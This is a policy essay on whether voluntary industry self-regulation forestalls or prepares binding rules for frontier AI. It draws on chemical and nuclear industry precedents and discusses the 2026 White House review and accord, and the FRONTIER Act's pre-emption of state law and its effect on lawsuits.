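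Governments also sponsor voluntary schemes. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) argues that these may be weak tools that a government uses when political opposition has made anything stronger infeasible, whereas earlier economists had treated them as a cheap way to pre-empt clumsy regulation. In that case, the scheme would not be the reason no law followed, because the opposition would have stopped the law anyway.

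### A bargain between industry and the public

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models political pre-emption, using pollution as the example. Firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to organise politically, which takes time and money because they have to learn about the problem, find each other and pay for lobbying. If they organise, they and the firms lobby against each other, and the result determines how strict the binding rule is. If they don't, there is no binding rule.

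Consumers organise for a political fight only if they would gain more from it than organising costs them. They gain less when firms have already cut some of their pollution, because there is less left to fight about. The firms therefore look for the smallest cut that reduces the consumers' gain to the cost of organising, and they make it if it costs them less than the fight and the resulting rule would. If organising is so expensive that consumers wouldn't do it even without a cut, the firms do nothing.

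Economists had long studied how a company keeps competitors out of its market by making entry unprofitable, for example by building extra capacity. The firms in this model keep the public out of politics by making it more attractive to stay out. Their cuts benefit consumers whether or not consumers organise, but the benefit is larger if they don't, so organising is no longer worthwhile.

Maxwell and colleagues view self-regulation more favourably than most critics do. They find conditions under which self-regulation, if it occurs, leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off once the costs of influencing policy are included. Firms must prefer it because they chose it. Consumers cannot have lost either, because they could still have organised, with pollution already lower. Both sides also save the money they would have spent on lobbying.

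The article also tests the model on toxic chemical releases, using membership in conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation. Firms reduced their releases when that threat grew. This is decent evidence that firms respond to political pressure, but it does not show that their cuts prevented any particular law.

The favorable result depends on several assumptions that fit AI badly. Consumers must know how much the firms have done and how much danger remains. The cuts must also last, as they do when a factory installs a chimney filter, but an AI company can quickly rewrite a safety policy. Finally, the people who decide whether to fight for regulation must be the ones who bear the harm, but a catastrophe caused by an American model could kill people in other countries, who have no vote on American law.

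### When the public gains and when it loses

Suppose a binding rule would cost an industry 10 units and prevent harm worth 20. A voluntary scheme would cost 1 and prevent harm worth 6. If the rule came later, the industry could count that 1 towards the cost of complying. The scheme would also reassure legislators, making the rule a fifth as likely.

If a binding rule had a 50 per cent chance of being adopted, the scheme reduces that chance to 10 per cent. The industry's expected cost is then 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.9, and the expected harm prevented is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 6, or 7.4. The table compares this with doing nothing and repeats the calculation for a rule that had a 20 per cent chance.

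| Situation | Chance of the rule | Industry's expected cost | Expected harm prevented | Harm prevented minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely rule, no scheme | 50% | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Likely rule, with scheme | 10% | 1.9 | 7.4 | 5.5 |
| Unlikely rule, no scheme | 20% | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Unlikely rule, with scheme | 4% | 1.36 | 6.56 | 5.2 |

The industry gains in both cases, but the public gains only when the rule was unlikely. On these figures, the industry gains from the scheme if the original chance of a rule was above about 12 per cent, and the public gains if it was below about 35 per cent, so both gain between those two points. Above 35 per cent the public loses, and the industry gains more the likelier the rule was. A scheme therefore deserves the most suspicion when it appears just as a strong bill is about to pass.

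The last column, however, shows that the scheme slightly raises the total even when the rule had a 50 per cent chance, because it prevents some harm very cheaply. The industry saves 3.1 and the public loses 2.6. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, consumers would reject the scheme and organise, unless organising would have cost them more than 2.6.

The outcome also depends heavily on how far the scheme reduces the chance of a rule, which nobody knows. If that chance starts at 50 per cent, the public loses only if the scheme pushes it below about 29 per cent. If it starts below 30 per cent, the public cannot lose even if the scheme prevents the rule entirely. If the scheme instead made a rule more likely, raising the chance from 20 to 40 per cent, the expected harm prevented would rise from 4 to 11.6.

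The example leaves out delay. If its figures are yearly amounts, Congress would take three years to bring the rule into force, and the scheme can start at once, then the scheme prevents harm of 18 before the rule would have taken effect. If the scheme then holds up the rule, each extra year of delay adds harm of 14, the difference between what the rule and the scheme prevent. The public is still better off with the scheme if the delay is one year, but worse off if it is two.

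### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry was already unpopular. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 study by King and Lenox, reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In October 1989, the industry's main trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care and required its members to take part. The trade magazine *Chemical Processing* records the view that the programme began as a way to head off an avalanche of regulation.

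Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes required companies to reduce waste but didn't specify how much, so using less office paper could count. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody outside the company had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

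King and Lenox tested the programme against government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. About 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Because the members were large, they owned about a third of the plants.

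Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members, falling behind by about 0.045 points a year on a scale where companies typically differed by 0.8. The study also found that after the programme began, the yearly rate at which firms cut their total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 among members.

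These results don't prove that the programme made its members worse. In a stricter test, which compared each firm only with itself over time, the effect of membership was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Few firms joined or left during the period, so this test could reveal little. Members may also have reported their early emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier, or improved in ways the records did not cover. It is safer to conclude that membership brought no visible improvement in emissions, although the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by almost half.

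King and Lenox favour opportunism as the explanation. A company could join for the reputation and leave the work to others, while the public could no longer tell clean firms from dirty ones. Lenox (2004) adds in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so each firm has less reason to make it succeed.

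Responsible Care did not stop Congress from legislating. In 1990, a year after the launch, Congress ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate 189 toxic air pollutants and to require chemical plants to plan against accidents. That bill had been years in the making, so the programme may have come too late to affect it.

Chemical plant security is a better test. After the September 2001 attacks, a Senate committee unanimously approved a bill that would have made plants assess and reduce their vulnerability to terrorists. Chemical companies lobbied against the bill, and the full Senate never voted on it. Meanwhile, the trade association had adopted its own mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to its spokesman in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Congress did not authorise binding security rules until October 2006.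 By then the association was asking for a federal law, partly because its members were paying for security while other companies were not.

The industry's programme seems to have first delayed binding rules and then built support for them. It gave senators a reason to wait, and later gave participating companies a reason to want their competitors bound. But the programme may not have caused the whole delay. Republicans, who were less keen on the bill, won control of the Senate in November 2002 and might have stopped it anyway.

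### The nuclear operators and their regulator

American nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Its inspectors, many of them on loan from other plants, visit each plant and judge how well it is run. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who found that INPO was highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Rees had no group of plants outside INPO to compare, so his finding rests on a close study of the industry instead of a statistical test.

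INPO had several advantages over the chemical programme. It dealt with fewer companies, and they hardly competed because states regulated their prices. Above all, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant. INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which could then inspect for itself. In one case the commission ordered a shutdown, and operators knew that ignoring INPO could lead to the same outcome.

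INPO's voluntary training accreditation helped delay one binding rule by about eight years. In 1982 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to issue regulations or guidance on training nuclear plant staff. The commission instead endorsed INPO's accreditation in 1985 and left it voluntary. A federal appeals court held in 1990 that Congress had required something binding, and the commission issued a rule in 1993. The rule used the same approach to training, so INPO had already worked out most of its content, and the plants had been training their staff that way in the meantime.

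King concludes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective schemes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. A scheme that ended the threat of regulation would therefore lose part of what made its members comply. INPO avoided this problem because it never replaced the commission.

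Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, and an accident at one would damage all the others. But AI companies compete fiercely, and no agency can close them down for ignoring an evaluator, so a voluntary AI scheme would start out closer to the chemical industry's Responsible Care program than to the nuclear industry's scheme.

### From company promises to state law

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments to President Joe Biden. They promised, among other things, to have experts attack their models before release and to protect the model weights. Eight more companies joined in September. A White House fact sheet that month presented the commitments as steps to take now, while the administration moved "urgently on regulatory action".

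The promises did not delay that action for long. In October 2023 Biden issued an executive order that required developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to notify the government before training and to share their safety tests, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*. President Donald Trump rescinded it at the start of his second term. The commitments therefore look like modest preparation for the order, and an election did more than any voluntary scheme to remove it. Congress was holding hearings in 2023 but was nowhere near passing a licensing law, so the commitments had little to replace.

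State legislators turned company practice into law more directly. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that set out which dangerous abilities would trigger which safeguards, and other developers followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to write such policies. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, required large developers to publish one, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, took a similar approach. Anthropic also offered legislators a model text. CSIS describes the process as a "complex coevolution between governments and companies" and finds that modest bills mirroring industry practice became law while the most demanding ones failed.

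The best-known failed bill was California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and to hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. His main stated objection was that it singled out large models regardless of their use. He did not argue that the companies' promises made a law unnecessary.

The duty to use outside evaluators fared worse than the duty to publish. According to CSIS, the first version of New York's bill included it, but it met fierce opposition and was removed before the bill was signed. California legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final version. On this point, both laws require developers only to disclose whether they use outside evaluators, so a company can comply by saying that it does not.

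Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's reports when the bill was signed, so at least one developer had tried what Illinois was requiring. California has since created a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The timing suggests that voluntary reviews helped prepare the way for binding rules, though alarm about Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 might have been enough to pass the Illinois bill by itself.

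The state laws are the best evidence from AI that voluntary practice prepares the way for binding rules. They also show how it can lock in a weak standard, because a law that requires each company to publish its own framework lets the company decide how strict that framework is. Without the companies' frameworks, legislators would have had to write the requirements themselves, as the sponsors of SB 1047 largely did, and neither state would likely have passed a law in 2025. It is harder to say whether the alarm of 2026 would then have produced a stronger law, but the existing laws have not stopped legislators from adding to them.

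### The voluntary review of June 2026

By May 2026 the Trump administration, which had opposed AI regulation, was worried enough about Mythos to consider reviewing models before release. CSIS reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, spoke of an order that would let companies release models only after they had been "proven safe". Trump then postponed signing one version because he had concerns about it. Less than two weeks later he signed another, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026).

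The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* told officials to develop classified tests of what models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners.

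The order also provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing AI models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because Congress could still require a licence and officials kept whatever powers other laws gave them.

They soon used those powers. On 12 June the government imposed an export control that blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic temporarily switched the models off. OpenAI made significant changes to its next model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the demands excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report.

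In August the White House agreed the details of the review with leading developers but did not plan to publish them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the framework appears to leave out models with public weights, and that a person familiar with it said nobody had clearly defined which models pose a national-security risk. Smaller developers fear that customers will prefer models that seem to have the government's approval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

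The voluntary review probably did not replace a compulsory one. Hassett's words suggest that officials at least considered making review compulsory, but Hatheway (2026) pointed out at the time, in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, that the plan reported in early May would not necessarily have let the government block a release. Given Trump's reluctance to sign even a similar order, the realistic alternative was probably no formal review at all, with officials continuing to improvise. Lyon's account of weak tools in hostile politics fits this case well.

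The order also did not visibly slow Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a bipartisan group released a draft federal law the same week. The FRONTIER Act followed seven weeks later. The review gives government testers experience, but it does less to prepare for binding rules than it could because the tests are classified. A civilian regulator could not easily build on them, and outside researchers cannot check their quality.

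### A standards body that starts out voluntary

Companies that disliked the government's improvised demands began to ask for something more predictable. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokerage firms fund and which polices them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that participation would be voluntary at first, but would become a condition of deploying a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

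Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan for a similar body that would report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop the plan. According to Claims Journal's reprint, it was still unclear what kind of tests there would be and where the money would come from. Hassabis's proposal included a promise to go from voluntary to compulsory, but nobody has shown that the White House plan did.

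In early September the administration was still only "reportedly considering" such a body, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). Later that month, in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argued for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator controlled by the White House. The plan's status since then is unclear, and the White House has pursued a looser arrangement with the companies.

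If the body did open on Hassabis's terms, it would be the clearest attempt yet to prepare a binding rule through a voluntary one. The weak point is the phrase "once the process has proven itself", since someone would have to decide when that had happened. FINRA's history shows how long the change to a binding rule could take. Congress allowed brokers to form self-regulating associations in 1938, and FINRA's predecessor opened the next year. Membership had great commercial advantages but remained legally optional until Congress made it compulsory in 1983. The delay posed little danger to the public because federal securities law bound brokers whether or not they joined. An AI developer that stayed out of a voluntary body would face much less regulation.

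Competitors who agree on standards and punish anyone who breaks them may violate antitrust law, and King and Lenox give this as one reason the chemical association could not be tougher. A supervised body would have helped, because Congress can authorise such a body to discipline its members, as it has for brokers.

### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of control:

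- internal controls on models during training and use;
- an internal team to check that the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the auditor and the internal team.

The accord came after a series of break-ins by AI agents, as calls for a law were growing. Trump called it "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal means of enforcement. The companies will also set safety standards among themselves, which Crowell & Moring thinks may raise antitrust concerns.

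Its supporters immediately used it to argue that the problem was under control. David Sacks, the president's adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed but called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text allows for both views, saying that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time".

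Of the AI schemes so far, the accord looks most like an attempt to replace binding rules. Baker Botts says the administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping legislation in favour of self-policing. But a strong federal law was unlikely in the autumn of 2026 with or without the accord, and in November Representative Trahan outlined changes that would toughen the FRONTIER Act. The accord's effect may come in 2027, when Democratic majorities could send Trump a bill. He could then cite the accord as a reason to veto it, and Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him.

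On 3 December the companies agreed with officials to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees will aim to meet by that date to review compliance, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors may therefore start work before the companies have agreed on the standards to audit against, and could then check only whether each company does what it says.

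### Making a voluntary stage lead somewhere

Legislators can affect whether a voluntary scheme forestalls binding rules or leads to them. Congress could pass a short law now making voluntary evaluation compulsory on a fixed date, unless Congress voted to postpone it. This would reverse the usual advantage of delay, because companies that wanted more time would have to ask for it. The date should leave evaluators a year or two to hire staff and try out their methods. A bad test would be harder to change once it was compulsory, so the law should fix the duty to be evaluated and let a regulator revise the tests.

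The companies should also have less say over the standard than over the testing equipment. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that only funders outside the industry should pay to define what "safe" and "tested" mean, while developers help fund shared tools that every evaluator can use. This would make it harder for a company to write a standard it already meets, though the industry would still have some influence because so many of the experts work for developers.

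INPO's experience suggests that bad results should go to someone who can act on them. Today, an evaluator that finds a dangerous fault can tell the developer, and may be able to tell the public if its contract allows. The accord's signatories could agree to have their auditors report serious unresolved faults to the Commerce Department and the congressional committees considering the FRONTIER Act. This would require no new law, and members of Congress would have the auditors' findings when deciding whether to pass one.

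## What a federal certificate does to state law, lawsuits and foreign approval

If Congress passes a certification law, courts will have to decide whether states may still require more of AI developers than the federal government does, and whether people harmed by a certified model may still sue. In aviation, courts have disagreed about such lawsuits for decades, and their answer depends on whether the complaint is about how a crew flew the aircraft or how a manufacturer designed it.

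### Three ways federal law displaces state law

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so federal law overrides a state rule when Congress intends it to. Congress can state that intention in a statute, which is called express pre-emption. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, forbids states to regulate an airline's prices, routes or services. Under field pre-emption, the statute need not mention state law. Judges infer from the thoroughness of federal regulation that Congress meant to exclude the states from the whole subject, and even a state rule that agrees with the federal one is then invalid.

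Conflict pre-emption is narrower. It removes a state rule only if obeying both it and the federal rule is impossible, or if the state rule would obstruct what Congress was trying to do. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a woman injured in a 1987 Honda sued because the car had no driver's airbag. The Supreme Court blocked her suit, even though the federal statute had a clause preserving ordinary lawsuits. The Court reasoned that federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, and that a verdict for her would have taken that choice away.

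A verdict in a lawsuit can work like a regulation. If a jury finds a design defective, every manufacturer with a similar design has a reason to change it.

### Turbulence, a carburettor and a balloon

In August 1991, an American Airlines flight from New York to San Juan hit severe turbulence, and several passengers were hurt. They argued that the pilots should have avoided the storm or warned them. In *Abdullah v. American Airlines* (1999), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that federal law occupied the field of air safety, so a jury had to judge the pilots by the FAA's rules, which include a general ban on careless or reckless flying, rather than by a local standard of care. But passengers could still collect damages under local law if the pilots had broken the federal standard.

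The same court took a different view of aircraft design. David Sikkelee died in 2005 when his Cessna crashed after take-off in North Carolina, and his widow blamed a faulty carburettor. The engine's manufacturer, Lycoming, replied that the FAA had approved the design with a type certificate. In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016), the court confined *Abdullah* to the operation of aircraft and let the design suit go ahead under state law, because a type certificate shows only that a design meets the FAA's minimum standards. The judges also reasoned that Congress would hardly have needed a 1994 law barring most suits over small aircraft more than 18 years old if a type certificate already barred such suits.

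Lycoming then argued conflict pre-emption, on the grounds that it could not change an approved design without the FAA's permission. The court rejected this in 2018 because nothing showed that the FAA would have refused. Other appeals courts differ somewhat on what federal law pre-empts, but a type certificate is generally only evidence of care. Boeing had one for the 737 MAX and still accepted liability in 2021 to the families of those killed in the Ethiopia crash.

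Federal law treats medical devices differently. In 1996 a doctor inflated a Medtronic balloon catheter in Charles Riegel's artery beyond its rated pressure, and it burst. Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery and sued over the catheter's design and labelling. The Supreme Court ruled against him 8–1 in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). A 1976 law forbids states to impose any device "requirement" that differs from or adds to the federal ones, and the Court held that the duties a jury enforces in an injury suit count as requirements.

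The depth of the federal review mattered too. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application for the kind of approval that Medtronic's catheter had. Most devices get a lighter review, averaging 20 hours, to check that they are equivalent to something already on sale. The Court had decided in 1996 that this lighter review does not bar suits over a device's design. The maker of a fully approved device can still be sued for breaking the FDA's rules.

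Approval by a federal agency therefore has no automatic effect on lawsuits. Medtronic was protected and Lycoming was not, largely because Congress wrote a clause about state requirements into the medical device law and never wrote one for aircraft designs. Legislators can choose either result for AI, and their most important choice is whether to include such a clause.

### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

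Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, in the July 2026 text before the U.S. House of Representatives, would expressly pre-empt some state law. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: outside auditing, incident reporting, and disclosures about catastrophic risk. The auditing clause covers any rule related to catastrophic risk that makes a developer obtain a certificate or other approval before releasing a model, so states could not set up their own aviation-style certificates for that risk.

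States would keep laws that apply to everyone and do not target AI developers. They could also regulate the people and companies that use AI, protect minors, and set terms for their own purchases. State attorneys general who opted in could help enforce the federal rules by seeking penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

This pre-emption is much narrower than that in the June draft, which had led Bullock to conclude that the draft would do more harm than good. The sponsors spent seven weeks reworking it. A press release on Capitol Releases quotes him calling the July version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he still wanted some flaws fixed.

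The ban on state rules also became permanent; in the June draft, it would have lasted three years. Keith quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objecting that even "three years is a lifetime in AI". Fiefia's bill, HB 286, is a good test case for section 9. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill would have required large developers to publish a safety plan, report incidents within 15 days and publish a child protection plan for chatbots that many minors might use. It would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue. The bill died in Utah's senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed".

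If Fiefia revives the bill, as he plans to, section 9 would pre-empt the requirements for a safety plan and incident reports. The child protection plan would survive under the exception for minors. The whistleblowers' right to sue would probably survive too, because it does not fall within any of the three areas.

Illinois's annual audits, due to begin in 2028, would be a more important loss. The summary from Trahan's office lists the Illinois law, along with those of California and New York, as a target of the clause. The bill's text is less clear because it does not define "new". Illinois could argue that a duty already on its books is not new, while a developer would reply that any duty beyond the federal ones is new. Judges give a sponsor's summary much less weight than the words of the statute, so Congress should settle the point in the text.

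A bigger problem is that section 9 would apply at once, while large developers would have up to a year to publish the safety frameworks that the bill requires. During that year California could not enforce its own requirement to publish one. The gap would be longer for independent verification, which cannot start until the government has licensed somebody to do it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) makes this objection in its statement *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, and expects the new market for assessments to take years to develop. Congress could easily close these gaps by having each state duty lapse on the day its federal replacement takes effect.

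ARI also worries that the clause could reach laws meant to protect patients and consumers, and the text gives some grounds for this. The parts on disclosure and auditing are mostly limited to catastrophic risk, but the part on incidents covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without that limit. Section 9 might therefore forbid a state from requiring developers of diagnostic models to tell the state health department when a model's safeguards failed and patients were hurt, even though that harm would not count as catastrophic under the bill.

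The clause is surprisingly weak in another respect, because its three areas concern information and checking. A state could apparently still order a developer to keep the ability to shut a model down, though it could not require an outside audit of whether the developer had done so. California may test this. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations for AI safety laws that include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers. Section 9 would threaten parts of the oversight but might not affect the standards, unless a court found that they obstructed the federal scheme.

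### What section 9 does to a lawsuit

Section 9 doesn't mention lawsuits, but it bars states from enforcing any "other requirement", and after *Riegel* a developer would certainly argue that this includes a jury's verdict. The argument should fail in most cases, because a claim that a company released a badly designed model is not about disclosure, auditing or incident reports, and ordinary negligence law applies to everyone.

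A claim that the developer failed to warn people is closer to being pre-empted, because the bill's first area includes telling the public about a model's capabilities in connection with catastrophic risk, which a duty to warn could require. The exception for generally applicable laws should still save the claim. But under *Geier*, a developer could invoke conflict pre-emption by arguing that Congress deliberately left some choice to the company. A sentence stating that compliance with the Act is no defence to an injury suit would make that argument harder, though the plaintiff in *Geier* lost despite a similar sentence.

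The injured person would usually have one defendant fewer, because of the immunity that the bill gives licensed evaluators.

### A floor instead of a ceiling

On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would change section 9 from a ceiling on state law to a floor. The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The new bill text had not appeared by the end of the month. Broadband Breakfast also reported that Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, would reject a federal ceiling and is drafting his own testing and auditing bill with a floor.

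A stricter state audit law would therefore survive, but someone would have to decide what counts as stricter. Suppose a state requires two audits a year but lets the auditor sell other services to the developer, while federal law requires one audit a year and bans financial ties. Neither law is plainly more protective. Federal medical privacy rules set a similar floor, and the regulations define when a state rule is "more stringent". An AI law would need a definition like that. The simplest solution is to keep every federal duty in force and add the state's requirements to it, so that the developer in this example would have two audits a year, both by auditors with no other financial ties to it.

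Companies dislike that idea. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that federal pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, and about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Very few of those laws concern the certification of frontier models, so the figure has little bearing on section 9. The association's head, Matt Schruers, makes a better argument from experience with online safety, where some states require websites to verify users' ages while limiting the personal information that would let them do it.

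Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave real conflicts to conflict pre-emption, according to Keith. That would resolve Schruers's example, since a company that cannot obey both laws is excused from the state one, but it wouldn't help companies that can obey both but find it expensive.

Aviation suggests that a federal ceiling on state rules is easiest to justify when a federal agency examines and approves each AI model. An airliner cannot have one wing design for Ohio and another for Texas, so if each state could refuse a design, the strictest state would decide for the whole country. Requiring approval before release raises the same problem for AI, but requiring disclosure doesn't, because a developer can send California one report and New York another at modest cost. The FRONTIER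 Act as introduced would impose a ceiling on certification while leaving the decision to release a model with its developer.

### What the companies want

OpenAI's June blueprint calls for "reverse federalism", which Khan describes as writing recent and pending state laws into federal law. This would preserve the substance of the state rules as they stood in mid-2026. Whether a state could later require stronger audits would depend on how Congress worded the pre-emption clause. OpenAI has long wanted fewer separate state rules, and in March 2025 it asked the White House for relief from state AI bills as part of a voluntary partnership with the government. The blueprint would keep developers liable for severe harms.

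Anthropic's record is mixed. In a June 2025 newspaper essay, Amodei opposed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws but accepted that a federal transparency standard could supersede the states' own. Nathan Calvin criticised the draft bill that Anthropic gave Congress in 2026 for how far it would displace state law. Anthropic made its clearest statement on lawsuits in 2024, when it suggested in response to California's SB 1047 that, if a catastrophe happened, the quality of the developer's safety plan should help decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A company with a weak plan would then find it harder to defend itself, and nobody would lose the right to sue.

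### An order without a statute

President Trump has tried to restrain the states without waiting for Congress. After the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 that December. It told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for certain federal broadband money. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department was to list those laws.

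Butler is right that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order tells federal lawyers what to argue, but only a judge can accept the argument, and the lawyers need an existing federal law that the state rule conflicts with. The Federal Trade Commission offered one on 1 July 2026, when it sought comment on a statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is pre-empted to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to pre-empt such laws. Courts have not yet settled the question.

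Federal pressure may still lead states to weaken their laws. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged Colorado's law in court, and in May 2026 the governor signed a weaker replacement before any judge had ruled. EPIC complained that the replacement dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits were not the only cause, since Colorado's politicians had been trying to rewrite the law almost since they passed it. Under the order, a stricter state audit law would remain legally valid but would cost the state money, including legal fees. The task force's job does not cover private injury suits.

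| Proposal | A state law requiring stricter audits | An injured person's lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Barred, subject to the dispute over "new" | Probably survives against the developer, but seldom against a licensed evaluator |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Survives if it is more protective | Probably survives, though the final wording will matter |
| Anthropic | At risk, since its draft bill would have displaced significant parts of state law | Survives under its 2024 position, with the safety plan as evidence |
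| OpenAI's blueprint | Depends on the pre-emption clause | Survives for severe harms |
| Executive Order 14365 | Stays in force unless a court strikes it down | Unaffected |

### Trading a certificate for protection from lawsuits

None of these would give a developer the protection Medtronic has. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed something closer in April 2025. The government would license private bodies to certify developers that chose to apply, and no one could sue a certified developer over harm caused by a customer's misuse of its model. If a fraudster used a certified model to empty someone's bank account, the victim could sue the fraudster but not the developer. The protection would not cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the government could withdraw a certifier's licence for neglecting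 its work.

California's SB 813, introduced in 2025 by state senator Jerry McNerney and backed by Fathom, took a similar approach. An early version would have had the state attorney general designate the private certifiers, and would have given certified developers a defence against suits for personal injury and property damage. This defence was broader than Ball's, which covered only misuse by other people. The bill stalled in the state senate that year.

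The bargain has advantages. Voluntary certification needs some reward, or only the careful companies will pay for it. A certifier can also tell a developer what to do before a disaster, whereas a jury decides what was reasonable afterward, case by case and without much technical knowledge. Heavy liability can suppress useful products too. American manufacturers built about 18,000 light aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. They blamed much of the decline on lawsuits, although a recession and high fuel prices had also hurt them. After Congress passed its 18-year limit in 1994, Cessna resumed making small piston aircraft, which it had stopped doing in 1986.

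The objection is that the public would give up a deterrent before anyone knew whether the certificate was a good substitute. Suppose, hypothetically, that there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a customer will use a model to cause $2 billion of damage, and that a filter costing $5 million a year would halve that chance. The filter would reduce the expected annual damage from $20 million to $10 million, so it is well worth buying.

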